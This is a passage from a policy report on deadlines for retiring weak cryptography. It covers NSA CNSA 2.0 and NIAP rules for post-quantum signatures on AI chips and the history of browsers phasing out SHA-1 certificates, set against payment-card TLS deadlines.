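- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support it.
- By 31 December 2031, its use is mandatory.

The words "unless otherwise noted" accompany all three. They make it unclear whether a cloud service, for example, has until 2031 or 2033.

Stern's March 2026 slides describe the general dates as the default and say that particular product lines or technologies may get their own timelines. Ivezic interprets the 2022 list as still in force, and *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a guide on the same website, says that "unless otherwise noted" means the old 2033 dates apply to the hardest cases. But the December 2024 FAQ no longer includes the list, and *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by atsec, a company that tests security products, says that several of the old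 dates have moved forward.

The general dates are safer for planning. A buyer who relied on 2033 would need to show that the old list still counts as an exception, and the NSA's current FAQ gives little support for that. For firmware signing, however, a manufacturer would be wise to keep to the 2030 date because it is earlier than the general one.

The rules could soon change again. NSPM-12 gave the committee 90 days to review its existing policies and another 90 to withdraw or revise them. The second period ends around 9 December 2026.

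### Why firmware signing comes first

When a chip starts, its first boot code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. This code and the key it uses are often permanent. If they rely on elliptic curves, a later update couldn't protect the chip from forged firmware, because the permanent code would still accept a forged signature at the next start.

If a chip checks firmware with LMS from the start, its manufacturer can safely send it new software years later, including support for other post-quantum algorithms. The NSA therefore wants these firmware checks in place long before the rest of the system changes, and expected some products with long lives to have them in 2025. LMS and XMSS were also ready sooner, since NIST had standardised them and set up a way to test them while ML-DSA was still a draft.

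However, a chip could meet the firmware deadline and still produce forgeable attestations. The chip uses the manufacturer's public key to check firmware before running it, but signs attestations with its own private key to prove its identity to others. If a GPU accepted only LMS-signed firmware but had a P-384 device identity key in its fuses, a forger who broke P-384 could still impersonate the chip.

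### Designing hardware that can change later

Stern asks manufacturers to make all new hardware at least upgradable to full quantum resistance. This "likely requires" a post-quantum signature for the root of trust, the part of a device that its other security checks depend on. The NSA adds that even equipment bought before the rules take effect should, where possible, have enough memory and processing power for the new algorithms.

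The extra memory isn't trivial for attestation. A P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 and its public key another 2,592. A chain of five certificates like the H100's would therefore hold about 36 kilobytes of keys and signatures. The private key is easier to store because a chip can regenerate it from a 32-byte seed, which is small enough to put in fuses at the factory.

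*Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, 2026), an NSA draft, specifies how certificates should use the new algorithms. It covers every component of a national security system that uses X.509 certificates, the standard format for websites and for device identities in SPDM. It would therefore probably cover a GPU's certificate chain, though it doesn't address AI chips specifically.

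Stern's 2026 slides also sketch a migration for a whole organisation:

| Year | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | Buy only equipment capable of quantum resistance, with a post-quantum root of trust in hardware |
| 1 | Create a post-quantum root key for the organisation's certificates |
| 2 | Give new devices post-quantum credentials, and old-style ones where needed |
| 3 | Switch protocols over and start retiring equipment that cannot change |
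| 4 and later | Consider turning off the old root |

The Department of War plans to create its post-quantum root in 2027. If that is its Year 1, the department could consider turning off the old root in 2030, though Stern gives no date. Doing so would work much like a stop-accepting date, because verifiers would reject every certificate that depended on the old root, including those of devices that still worked.

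### Enforcement through purchasing

Since 2001, government policy has required commercial products that protect national security systems to pass an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs. For each type of product, NIAP publishes a protection profile, which lists the security requirements the product must meet. A laboratory tests the product against the profile, and NIAP adds products that pass to a public list for buyers.

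NIAP tightened its rules in 2026. atsec reports that NIAP will refuse to evaluate products that don't meet at least CNSA 1.0 from 1 January 2027, and will stop adding them to its list from 1 July 2027. For products that don't meet CNSA 2.0, evaluations will end on 1 January 2028 and new listings on 1 January 2029. The 2028 rule applies to every cryptographic function in a product, so a vendor could not upgrade the encryption and leave the signatures unchanged.

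A GPU that signs with P-384 and hashes with SHA-384 would meet CNSA 1.0's signature and hashing requirements. If it met the other requirements, it could still enter evaluation during 2027, but it would have to finish and join the list before 2029.

This seems more lenient than Policy 15, which requires new purchases to comply with CNSA 2.0 from the start of 2027. The two are compatible because the NSA's FAQ allows exceptions in protection profiles. According to Stern, the NSA will have rewritten all its own profiles by the end of 2026. They will all require post-quantum protection for updates, but only some will require it throughout the product. A product bought in 2027 might therefore satisfy its profile and still use elliptic curves for something other than updates.

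NIAP has set something like a stop-issuing date, after which new products that use the old cryptography cannot join its list. It has not decided when to end the approval of older products by removing them from the list. Policy 15 partly fills this gap with its 2030 and 2031 deadlines.

The NSA has also made exceptions harder to keep. The 2024 update to Policy 15 cancelled waivers from the previous eight years. Systems that didn't meet CNSA 1.0 had six months to reach CNSA 2.0, or 90 days to request a new waiver. *CNSA 2.0 and the Future of Security* (Stern, 2025) quotes another part of the policy, which requires agencies to report their quantum-vulnerable systems every year until they fully comply. The requirement covers new purchases, so an agency that gets permission to buy an old design must keep reporting it.

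### Which date would apply to an AI chip?

The NSA's list of product types doesn't include AI accelerators, but several entries could apply to them. The chip's firmware signatures fit the first row, which has a 2030 deadline. A provider that rents out GPUs might call them part of a cloud service and claim the 2033 deadline. An agency might eventually describe an old cluster as legacy equipment, which also has until 2033. A GPU hardly counts as a constrained device.

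None of these describes attestation well, so the general dates probably apply. Suppose an intelligence agency buys GPUs that sign attestations with P-384 in December 2026 for a classified cluster. The agency would have to phase them out by the end of 2030, after only four years, unless NVIDIA can add ML-DSA-87 through firmware or the NSA grants an exception. If it bought the same GPUs in January 2027, it would need an exception from the start.

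The agency might avoid the problem by not using attestation. It owns the building and the servers, so it may not need remote proof from the chip. It would still have to deal with the chip's firmware signatures. A contractor hosting the same work in a shared data centre would find attestation harder to give up.

Military clusters that are not national security systems face similar dates. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy*, from June 2026, requires all the department's systems to support post-quantum cryptography or be phased out by the end of 2030, and to use it by the end of 2031, again "unless otherwise noted". According to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a product that upgrades its encryption but not its authentication doesn't count as post-quantum under this strategy, so a GPU with post-quantum encryption and P-384 attestation probably wouldn't qualify.

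### Where the rules stop

The NSA says it does not use these requirements to dictate algorithms outside national security systems. The rules can apply to a private data centre when it runs such a system for an agency. For example, NSPM-12 lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to agencies about systems that others operate for them. But a bank renting GPUs in the same data centre could keep accepting P-384 attestations after 2031, as could a company or government abroad.

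As with NIST's rules, these buyers may benefit indirectly if chip makers put ML-DSA-87 into every GPU. That would change new chips but not those already in private data centres, and private verifiers could still accept old signatures.

This is a serious limitation for AI governance, because proposals to check where exported chips are or what they run mainly concern private and foreign data centres. Even the verifier would fall under the civilian deadlines, not the NSA's, if the US Commerce Department ran it on an ordinary civilian system.

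## How did web browsers end SHA-1 certificates?

Browser makers ended SHA-1 certificates on the public web by programming their browsers to reject them. A browser acts as the verifier, checking a website's certificate before it shows the page, so its maker decides which signatures it accepts. NIST and the NSA have no such control over verifiers in private data centres.

The retirement of SHA-1 certificates ran from 2013 to 2017. Microsoft announced a cut-off date, and Google's Chrome began to warn visitors about certificates that would still be valid after that date. Certificate authorities, which sign websites' certificates, agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. In early 2017 browsers began to reject all remaining SHA-1 certificates, regardless of when they were issued. By then fewer than one in a thousand Firefox connections used them.

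The same sequence would not be safe for AI chips. An attack on SHA-1 has to start before an authority signs the certificate, so most of the danger ended when authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates, a year before browsers rejected the old ones. But someone who recovers a signing key with a quantum computer can forge certificates and attestations with any date on them.

### How a collision becomes a forged certificate

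An authority runs each certificate through a hash function and signs the resulting fingerprint, which is 160 bits long for SHA-1. If two different certificates have the same fingerprint, which is called a collision, a signature on one is also valid on the other.

An attacker who could find collisions would prepare two certificates, one for a website the attacker owns and one naming the attacker as a certificate authority. The attacker would ask a real authority to sign the first, then copy the signature onto the second. The attacker would have to guess beforehand everything the authority will write into the certificate, including its serial number, so authorities can make the attack harder by choosing serial numbers at random.

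Researchers carried out this attack in 2008 against MD5, an older hash function. Their forged authority could in principle have impersonated any secure website. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) recounts this attack and describes Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012. Flame's makers had used a secret MD5 attack to forge a signature on a Windows update.

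Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 calculations. In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang described a method that needed 2^69, around 2,000 times fewer but still too many to carry out. In 2013 Marc Stevens published a method that needed about 2^61.

These methods produce two files that begin with the same text, but a certificate forger would usually want a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two files can begin differently. Peteroy (2013), in *Security Advisory 2880823*, listed the work required for the best known attack of that kind on SHA-1 as 2^77.1, roughly 70,000 times more than for the simpler kind. Forged certificates were therefore further in the future than the 2^61 figure suggested.

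### Why Microsoft's date was not enough

Peteroy worked at Microsoft's security response centre. His November 2013 post also announced that Microsoft would stop recognising SHA-1 certificates after 2016. He pointed out that attacks on MD5 had improved for years before anybody forged a certificate, and that attacks on SHA-1 seemed to be progressing similarly.

Nine months later, the problem was growing. Sleevi (2014), in *Intent to Deprecate*, measured it with Google's public certificate logs. SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2016 made up about 14% of all certificates Google had seen between 2012 and 2014, up from 9.6% for 2012 to 2013. The share valid beyond the start of 2017 rose from about 4% to 6%.

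Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, blamed competition among the authorities. Any authority that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that still did. He also thought Microsoft had left itself so much room to change its plan that the authorities weren't taking the date seriously. Some could still sell five-year certificates, so SHA-1 might have remained in use in 2020.

Chrome had been unable to drop MD5, an older hash function, until December 2011, three years after researchers used it to forge a certificate, because too much of the internet still relied on it. When Chrome did drop it, security products in companies and schools stopped working. Sleevi wanted to avoid another "flag day", when everything people had neglected to update would break at once.

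### Chrome's graded warnings

In September 2014, Google (2014) announced that Chrome would show warnings for SHA-1 certificates based on their expiry dates. The warnings would become more severe over three versions of the browser, starting in November.

| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle |
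| June to December 2016 | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon | Lock with red X |

Chrome showed a warning for SHA-1 certificates that expired in 2017, but not for those that expired in 2015, because the later ones would stop working before their owners expected to replace them. In 2014, both were equally easy to attack. A site owner could remove the warning by installing a new SHA-256 certificate, which most authorities supplied for free, or a SHA-1 certificate that expired sooner.

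Website administrators complained in the comments under the announcement. One had about 50 certificates to replace and feared having to do it twice, because the supplier couldn't yet issue SHA-256 certificates. Another pointed out that Google's own websites used SHA-1 but escaped the warnings because their certificates lasted only three months. The same commenter argued that warnings about certificates that were still safe would train people to ignore warnings. On the mailing list where Sleevi had made his proposal, Ben Wilson of the certificate authority DigiCert wrote that a red slash was too severe for an algorithm that nobody had publicly broken.

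These complaints have some merit, since a visitor who saw the red X couldn't tell that it referred to a deadline more than a year away. But the warnings were aimed at site owners, who Sleevi said tended to ignore emails from their certificate authorities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took a gentler approach at first and planned warnings in a console for web developers, where ordinary visitors wouldn't see them.

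### The ban on new certificates

Certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. According to the forum's *Ballot 118* (2014), 27 members voted on 16 October 2014 to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites and intermediate authorities from 1 January 2016. Only SECOM, a Japanese authority, voted against. Because the rule applied to every authority, none could win customers by continuing to issue them.

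The ban did not cover root certificates. A browser keeps its own copy of each root and recognises it by identity, so it never relies on the root's signature on itself. The ballot also advised that from January 2015 authorities should not issue SHA-1 certificates expiring after 1 January 2017.

On 2 October 2015, Rick Andrews of Symantec, then a major certificate authority, proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year, provided that every certificate expired by the end of 2016. Entrust, Microsoft and Trend Micro backed the proposal. Andrews (2015) explained in *Ballot 152* that a few very large corporate customers needed more time because they had thousands of certificates to replace and did not allow changes to their systems at the end of the year.

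The expiry condition did not address the main concern, because every new signature gives an attacker another chance to use a collision. Andrews admitted this but relied on random serial numbers and a restriction that would stop an intermediate authority from creating further authorities. With that restriction, browsers would reject a forged certificate that named the attacker as an authority, but a forged certificate for a single website could still have worked.

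That month Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, urged the Forum to reject the extension. They had found a collision in SHA-1's inner function by choosing its starting value. The real SHA-1 fixes that value, so they had not broken it. But their attack took only about ten days on 64 GPUs. Using the speed they measured on that hardware, they estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. The security writer Bruce Schneier had estimated in 2012 that it would cost about $700,000 in 2015.

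Symantec and its backers withdrew the proposal on 12 October. Stevens and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the new estimate. The timing makes this plausible, and CIO's *Mozilla mulls early cutoff for SHA-1 digital certificates* also places the withdrawal after the research came out, but Andrews gave no reason in his withdrawal message.

A week later, Coclin (2015), in *Ballot 152*, told the Forum that some customers with large deployments of public certificates outside browsers still needed more time to change their hardware and software. Mill, in *Ballot 152*, replied that such systems shouldn't depend on public roots at all. He noted that big companies had Forum members to speak for them and the public did not, and he saw the decision as a test of whether the Forum could protect people who had no seat there.

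### Firefox's rollback

Browsers enforced the ban themselves. On 1 January 2016, Firefox 43 began rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with an issue date on or after that day. Few websites had such certificates, so Mozilla expected little trouble.

Mozilla had overlooked antivirus programs and company security scanners that intercept web traffic. When a user visits a secure site, such a product connects to the site itself, inspects the data and gives the browser a newly created substitute certificate. Some products signed these certificates with SHA-1, so Firefox received a new SHA-1 certificate for every secure site their users visited and blocked them all.

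Mozilla could not send these users a fix in the usual way because Firefox downloads updates over a secure connection, which it was now rejecting too. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) told them to install a new copy by hand, using another browser. The new version accepted SHA-1 again while Mozilla worked out how many people the change had affected.

Google had described almost the same failure with MD5 sixteen months earlier. A company updating its attestation verifiers could make a similar mistake if the update relied on attestations that the new software rejects.

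Mozilla tested more carefully before its next attempt. In December 2016 it sent Firefox users a small add-on that connected to a Mozilla website and examined the certificate it received. Mozilla recorded 2.8 million successful connections, all leading to the correct root. Another 26 connections led to a different root, but all of them had failed because the certificate named the wrong website. Mozilla then turned on SHA-1 rejection for a growing share of users, and the add-on repeated the connection test on each computer before changing the setting.

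### Old payment terminals and old phones

Payment terminals are the closest parallel to AI chips in this history, because their owners could not easily replace them or update their software. In February 2016 Worldpay, a large payment processor, asked the browser makers for nine new SHA-1 certificates. *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016) reports that Worldpay had missed the deadline through an oversight and that more than 10,000 terminals worldwide depended on the certificates. Mozilla allowed the exception.

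By that summer, companies that wanted an exception had to submit the exact contents of the certificates to the Forum before an authority signed them. This let outsiders look for a prepared collision while there was still time to refuse the request. The procedure was easy to get wrong. Stradling (2016) quotes Symantec's admission that it mistakenly issued eight real SHA-1 certificates in July while helping a customer apply. Symantec revoked the certificates.

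Old phones and computers posed a larger version of the same problem, since many could not read SHA-256 certificates at all. Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* measured the share of browsers that would lose access to secure sites because they lacked support for SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256. The share was below 1% in the United States, but 6.08% in China and 5.39% in Cameroon. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, joined Facebook in proposing a class of "legacy validated" certificates. Authorities would keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites that also offered SHA-256 to newer browsers.

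An attacker could use a forged certificate against anyone whose browser still accepted SHA-1, which in 2016 included users of up-to-date browsers. Feisty Duck reports that Sleevi opposed the proposal at length and that Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare argued that random serial numbers would reduce the danger, but the Forum kept its ban.

Some certificate authorities kept issuing SHA-1 certificates for old devices without breaking the ban. They asked modern browsers to remove an old root, which took it outside the Forum's rules, and kept signing with it. Old devices still trusted the root because nobody updated them. Stevens and colleagues found Cloudflare still selling SHA-1 certificates in 2017. This protected modern browsers but left owners of old devices exposed to forgery, probably without their knowledge.

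### WoSign's false dates

Public logs made it easy to find certificates that violated the ban, provided they weren't backdated. In February 2016, participants in Mozilla's policy forum searched the logs for SHA-1 certificates with issue dates in 2016. Reiss (2016) traced the results to intermediate authorities belonging to the US Department of Defense, Intel and Symantec. Some of these authorities chained only to roots that browsers had already dropped. According to Mozilla, Symantec also reported that it had issued five certificates after the deadline in response to requests customers made in 2015.

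This kind of search misses a certificate with a false issue date. The authority fills in that date, and Sleevi had warned in 2014 that authorities regularly altered it, some to help computers with slightly wrong clocks and others to avoid browsers' checks.

Mozilla concluded in 2016 that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had voted for the ban on issuing new SHA-1 certificates, had evaded it by issuing certificates after the deadline and backdating them. A browser that blocked only SHA-1 certificates dated after the deadline would have accepted them.

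The penalty threatened WoSign's whole business. Chrome 56 stopped trusting any certificate that WoSign issued after 21 October 2016, as The SSL Store's *Browser Watch* describes. The same applied to StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought. Besides the backdating, The SSL Store reports other wrongly issued certificates and gross negligence.

Browser makers could impose this penalty because WoSign needed their trust to sell its certificates. A chip maker that backdated its device certificates would be harder to penalize if it were the only supplier of the chips its customers wanted.

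### Rejection in 2017

Browser makers considered an earlier final cut-off after the new cost estimate. Google's *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome* (2015) raised the possibility of 1 July 2016, and Wilson (2015) wrote in *Update to phasing out SHA-1 Certs* that Mozilla was also reconsidering its date. Both ultimately stayed close to the original date of January 2017.

The table shows when each browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities, and how it treated companies that ran their own private authorities.

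| Browser | Public certificates | Certificates from private company roots |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Rejected from version 56, late January 2017 | Companies could choose to allow them until 2019 |
| Firefox | Rejected for all users from 24 February 2017 | Still accepted |
| Edge and Internet Explorer 11 | Rejected from 9 May 2017 | Still accepted |
| Safari | Planned for spring 2017 | Support planned until late 2017 |

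Whalley (2016) explained in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* that the change would arrive with the new version of Chrome rather than on a set date, so browsers that weren't updated would still accept SHA-1 certificates. He also announced the exception for SHA-1 certificates from private roots. Google had planned a year earlier to reject these too, but now accepted that a company might want to make its own decision about the risk. A company that wanted to keep using them had to change a setting, and Chrome would then mark the pages as lacking security.

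Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) announced on 23 February that its block on SHA-1 certificates would reach all Firefox users the next day. Microsoft had been the first to name a date but missed it by more than four months, blocking the certificates in its browsers on 9 May with an exemption for private roots (Microsoft, 2017). DigiCert (2017) reported Apple's plans for Safari.

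On the day of Mozilla's announcement, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*). The attack, which they called SHAttered, took about nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor followed by about 100 years on a single GPU. They could finish because Google spread the work over many machines in several data centres.

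Google had hoped in 2014 that the web would move away from SHA-1 before anybody demonstrated an attack, and public websites nearly did. When the attack was demonstrated, Chrome had been rejecting SHA-1 certificates for about four weeks, Firefox was one day from finishing, and Microsoft needed another two and a half months. The attack produced two colliding PDFs that began with identical text. This is the simpler kind of collision, and it did not by itself let anyone forge a website certificate.

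Stevens was less satisfied. In CWI's *'Industry deprecation proved to be too slow'* (2017), he complained that many applications still used SHA-1 six years after NIST had officially deprecated it. His complaint went beyond websites to software distribution, electronic documents and card payments, which also relied on SHA-1. Flame is a reason to take him seriously, because its makers had their own working MD5 attack, which outsiders discovered only after the damage was done.

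A few SHA-1 certificates lasted much longer. In January 2026, Dickson (2026) told the Forum in *Voting Period Begins* that some intermediate authorities still had unexpired SHA-1 certificates. Authorities would have to revoke them by 15 September 2026. Zacharopoulos (2026) reported in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097* that all 26 authorities that voted were in favour. They included SECOM, the only opponent of the 2014 ban.

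### Did the warnings work?

SHA-1 certificates went from nearly universal to rare in about two and a half years. The surveys behind this estimate counted different things, so their figures don't form a single trend.

| Date | What the survey counted | Share using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Certificates issued worldwide | Over 98% |
| October 2015 | Leading websites | 24% |
| May 2016 | Use on the web, measured by Firefox | 3.5% |
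| October 2016 | Use on the web, measured by Firefox | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | Certificates found online | 2.5% |
| November 2016 | 11 million public websites | 35% |
| Around January 2017 | Connections in Firefox 50 | 0.09% |

The 98% comes from F5's *Security Sidebar*, a company blog that gives no source for it, so it is only a rough starting point. CIO took the 24% from SSL Pulse, a regular survey of secure websites. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) and its later test page.

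The two surveys from November 2016 differ by a factor of 14. AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017* gives the lower figure, and InfoQ (2016) reported the higher one, from the security company Venafi. The surveys may have counted different kinds of machines, such as office devices that few people visit. Firefox's measurements give more weight to busy sites, so they better indicate how many people a cut-off would affect. Even so, 0.09% of connections corresponded to about 300,000 computers, many of them payment systems unrelated to websites.

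Some evidence suggests that the 2017 cut-off led authorities to sell SHA-1 certificates that would expire before it. In October 2015 the internet company Netcraft found almost one million SHA-1 certificates in use. Authorities had issued 120,000 of them that year, but at most about 3% of those would expire after 1 January 2017. Chrome reserved its most severe warning for certificates that expired after the cut-off.

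That does not prove Chrome's warnings were responsible. The Forum had advised certificate authorities against the same certificates since January 2015, and Microsoft had said it would reject them. *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (Mutton, 2015) connected the move to newer algorithms with NIST's own ban. Old certificates were also continually expiring, and after January 2016 their owners could replace them only with ones that used a stronger algorithm.

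A fairer test would compare certificates that expired in December 2015 with those that expired in January 2016, but the published totals don't allow it. Site owners faced similar choices in both cases, but Chrome 41 showed warnings only for the second group. If that group had replaced its certificates much earlier than the first, the warnings would be a likely cause.

### Why ending issuance would not protect AI chips

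Bruce Morton of Entrust argued in 2014 that Chrome's warnings were unnecessary. Once certificate authorities stopped signing with SHA-1, attackers could no longer trick them into signing one of two certificates prepared to have the same hash. To forge a certificate from an existing signature, an attacker would need a second-preimage attack, which means finding another input with the same hash as the one already signed. This takes about 2^160 calculations on SHA-1 by trial and error, and Morton expected no practical attack before the last SHA-1 certificates expired in 2019.

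He was largely right about the mathematics, and the 2017 collision did not change that. Sleevi replied that browsers could not reliably tell when an authority had issued a certificate, as WoSign later proved. An attacker could also have prepared a colliding pair of certificates before 2016, had one signed and kept the forged one for later. Browsers therefore needed a date to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates, but most of the danger had passed by the time it arrived.

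The danger from elliptic-curve keys would remain after manufacturers stopped building chips with them. If NVIDIA stopped building chips with P-384 identity keys at the end of 2027 but verifiers kept accepting older chips, somebody with a quantum computer could still forge a 2026 chip's attestations in 2031. The attack needs only the public key in that chip's certificate.

The forger could also use an elliptic-curve key from higher up the certificate chain to date a nonexistent chip's certificate to 2027 and pass the chip off as old stock. WoSign had to risk its own business to backdate a certificate, but this forger would be using someone else's key.

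NVIDIA could publish a list of every genuine chip it had made so that verifiers could reject invented ones, but a forger could still impersonate a chip on the list. Checking the attestation's date would not help either, because a live attestation is always new.

| | SHA-1 collision | Recovered signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A new signature on one half of a prepared pair | A public key |
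| Can the attacker start from an old certificate? | No, without a much harder attack | Yes |
| Effect of a stop-issuing date | Removes most of the danger | Limits the number of vulnerable chips but protects none of them |
| Effect of a stop-accepting date | Removes what remains | Stops the forgeries at every verifier that enforces it |

A stop-issuing date would still be useful for AI chips, because each P-384 chip sold after that date would add to the number that have to be replaced or exempted later. Browsers could wait a year after issuance ended before rejecting old certificates. But verifiers of AI chips would have to stop accepting P-384 signatures before anyone could forge them, even if the newest P-384 chips were only a few years old.

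## How much notice was given, and were the dates kept?

Organisations that retire weak cryptography have given from 14 months to more than 13 years of notice. Four of the retirements below have passed their deadlines, and in each of them somebody missed or postponed an original date. The browsers' rejection of SHA-1 certificates stayed closest to schedule, with Microsoft about four months late. NIST postponed its ban on signing with 1024-bit RSA by three years.

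Deadlines for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms have so far moved earlier instead of later. The US government brought its 2035 target forward to 2030 and 2031 for sensitive civilian systems, and NIST has promised a faster timetable of its own. None of these dates has arrived, so they have not yet been subject to the pressure that delayed the other deadlines.

### The dates side by side

The stop-issuing dates in this table cover new signatures and purchases as well as new certificates. The notice period runs from the first announcement to the date originally set.

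| Case | Announced | Stop-issuing date | Stop-accepting date | Notice | Later change | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 1024-bit RSA signatures | 2005 | End of 2010 | None (agencies may verify old signatures) | 5 years | Postponed to end of 2013 | Agencies and suppliers |
| NIST, SHA-1 signatures | 2004 | End of 2010 | None (agencies may verify old signatures) | 6 years | Postponed to end of 2013 | Agencies and suppliers |
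| NIST, remaining uses of SHA-1 | 2022 | End of 2030 | No separate date | 8 years | None so far | Agencies and suppliers |
| Browsers, SHA-1 certificates | 2013 | 1 January 2016 | January 2017 | 3 years | Microsoft four months late | Site owners, owners of old phones and terminals |
| Card industry, early TLS | April 2015 | At once, for new systems | 30 June 2016 | 14 months | Postponed to 30 June 2018 | Merchants and payment processors |
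| NSA, CNSA 2.0 general dates | 2024 | 1 January 2027 | End of 2031 | 2 and 7 years | Under review | Agencies and suppliers |
| NIST, RSA and elliptic curves | November 2024 (draft) | None | End of 2035, for live signatures | 11 years | Faster timetable promised | Agencies and suppliers |
| US sensitive civilian systems | May 2022 | None | End of 2035 | 13 years | Brought forward to 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures | Agencies, probably contractors |

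The last column covers only the cost of replacing things. It leaves out the risk of postponement, which falls on different people. When the card industry gave merchants two more years, it left shoppers' card details under weak encryption for those two years without asking the shoppers.

### Deadlines that slipped

NIST rated 1024-bit RSA at about 80 bits of strength, which its 2005 key management guide treated as adequate only until the end of 2010. In December 2009, researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number, the largest factored publicly by then, and estimated that a 1024-bit number would take about a thousand times more work. The danger to 1024-bit keys was therefore foreseeable but not immediate.

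NIST circulated drafts of a gentler schedule during 2010. Barker and Roginsky's history of the guide records that the final version, the first edition of SP 800-131A, came out in January 2011. By then the original deadline had passed. NIST let agencies keep signing with 1024-bit RSA through 2013 but classed the keys as deprecated. The current plan for RSA and elliptic curves has a similar deprecation period between 2031 and 2035, but NIST planned this one years in advance.

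SHA-1 followed the same course at NIST. In 2004 the agency said it planned to phase the algorithm out by 2010, but the 2011 guide let agencies sign with it until the end of 2013. After that, they could still use it for purposes that do not depend on collision resistance, such as using a shared secret key to check that nobody has altered a message. In December 2022 NIST announced that these uses should end by 31 December 2030. If that date holds, retiring SHA-1 will have taken 26 years from the first announcement and 13 from the first public collision.

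The payment card case involved a protocol, SSL, rather than a signature. SSL and its successor, TLS, encrypt connections such as the one between a shopper's browser and a shop's website. In October 2014 Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on the last version of SSL. An attacker who controlled the network could make the browser's first attempts to connect fail until it fell back to SSL, then recover a login cookie one byte at a time, with about 256 attempts for each byte. POODLE worked because browsers and websites still accepted SSL even when both also supported TLS.

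The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which writes the security rules for companies that handle card payments, responded in April 2015 by giving companies until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and early TLS. Eight months later, PCI SSC's *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015) moved the deadline to June 2018, citing significant feedback from the industry and security experts. ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC pushes back SSL-to-TLS migration deadline* (2015) reports the council's explanation that "a lot of business issues" made the extension necessary. PCI SSC's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) states that the new dates replaced those in both of the council's April documents.

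The council kept some requirements in place when it extended the deadline. According to PCI SSC's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2016), new systems still could not rely on the old protocols, and service providers still had to offer a secure version by 30 June 2016. Merchants who wanted to move early could therefore find a provider that was ready. The extension gave the slowest companies more time without letting new systems depend on the old protocols. It would be sensible to postpone a date for AI chips in the same way.

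With the extension, companies had a little over three years from the first announcement to the final date, almost exactly as long as browser makers had given website owners. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the 14 months the council first allowed was clearly too short for its industry.

### Deadlines brought forward

The 2035 target dates to May 2022, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Four years later, Executive Order 14412 replaced it for high-value assets and high-impact systems with deadlines five years earlier for key establishment and four years earlier for signatures. Operators of these assets and systems have five and a half years from the order to replace their signatures.

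Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-15, turned the order into phases for civilian agencies:

| Years | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | List vulnerable systems and plan the migration |
| 2027 to 2028 | Run pilots and move some priority systems |
| 2028 to 2030 | Move priority systems to post-quantum key establishment |
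| 2031 | Move priority systems to post-quantum signatures |
| By 2035 | Finish the remaining systems |

Agencies get one year to migrate signatures. That may be enough for software, but an agency can't replace a cluster of GPUs in a year unless it has budgeted for it long before. If its chips sign attestations with P-384 keys stored in fuses, it would have to start buying replacements during the earlier phases. Vought tells agencies to build the migration into their existing schedules for replacing hardware.

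Moving dates forward also disrupted planning. Agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October 2026 and align them with NIST's report on the transition. NIST published the final report five days later, on 27 October, with a stricter status for strong keys such as P-384. A plan that followed the 2024 draft could therefore have been out of date within a week of being submitted. Five weeks after publishing the report, NIST announced that the timetable would change again.

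The postponements came much closer to the deadlines than the accelerations did. The card industry postponed its deadline six months before it was due, and NIST published its final extension for 1024-bit RSA just after the original date. Symantec's failed request for more SHA-1 certificates came in the last three months before the deadline. The US government brought the 2035 date forward while it was still nine years away. Shortening a deadline is easier when nobody has to switch anything off yet. Objections become more pressing as the date approaches, so the 2030 and 2031 dates could still slip.

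### Why some dates held better than others

The price of a replacement probably affected whether the dates were kept. Most website owners could get a new SHA-256 certificate free, and installing it was routine. Payment terminals were harder to replace, and both industries made exceptions for them. Browser makers let Worldpay have new SHA-1 certificates for its terminals in 2016. PCI SSC let some terminals keep using SSL and early TLS after June 2018, as long as their owners installed the latest patches and avoided weak ciphers.

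AI chips resemble the terminals more than the certificates, so their owners would probably ask for exceptions too. But the card industry's conditions for exceptions would not work for chips. A terminal may be safe from a particular attack on TLS because it lacks a feature the attack needs. A chip with a P-384 identity key has no comparable defence, since a quantum attacker needs only its public key.

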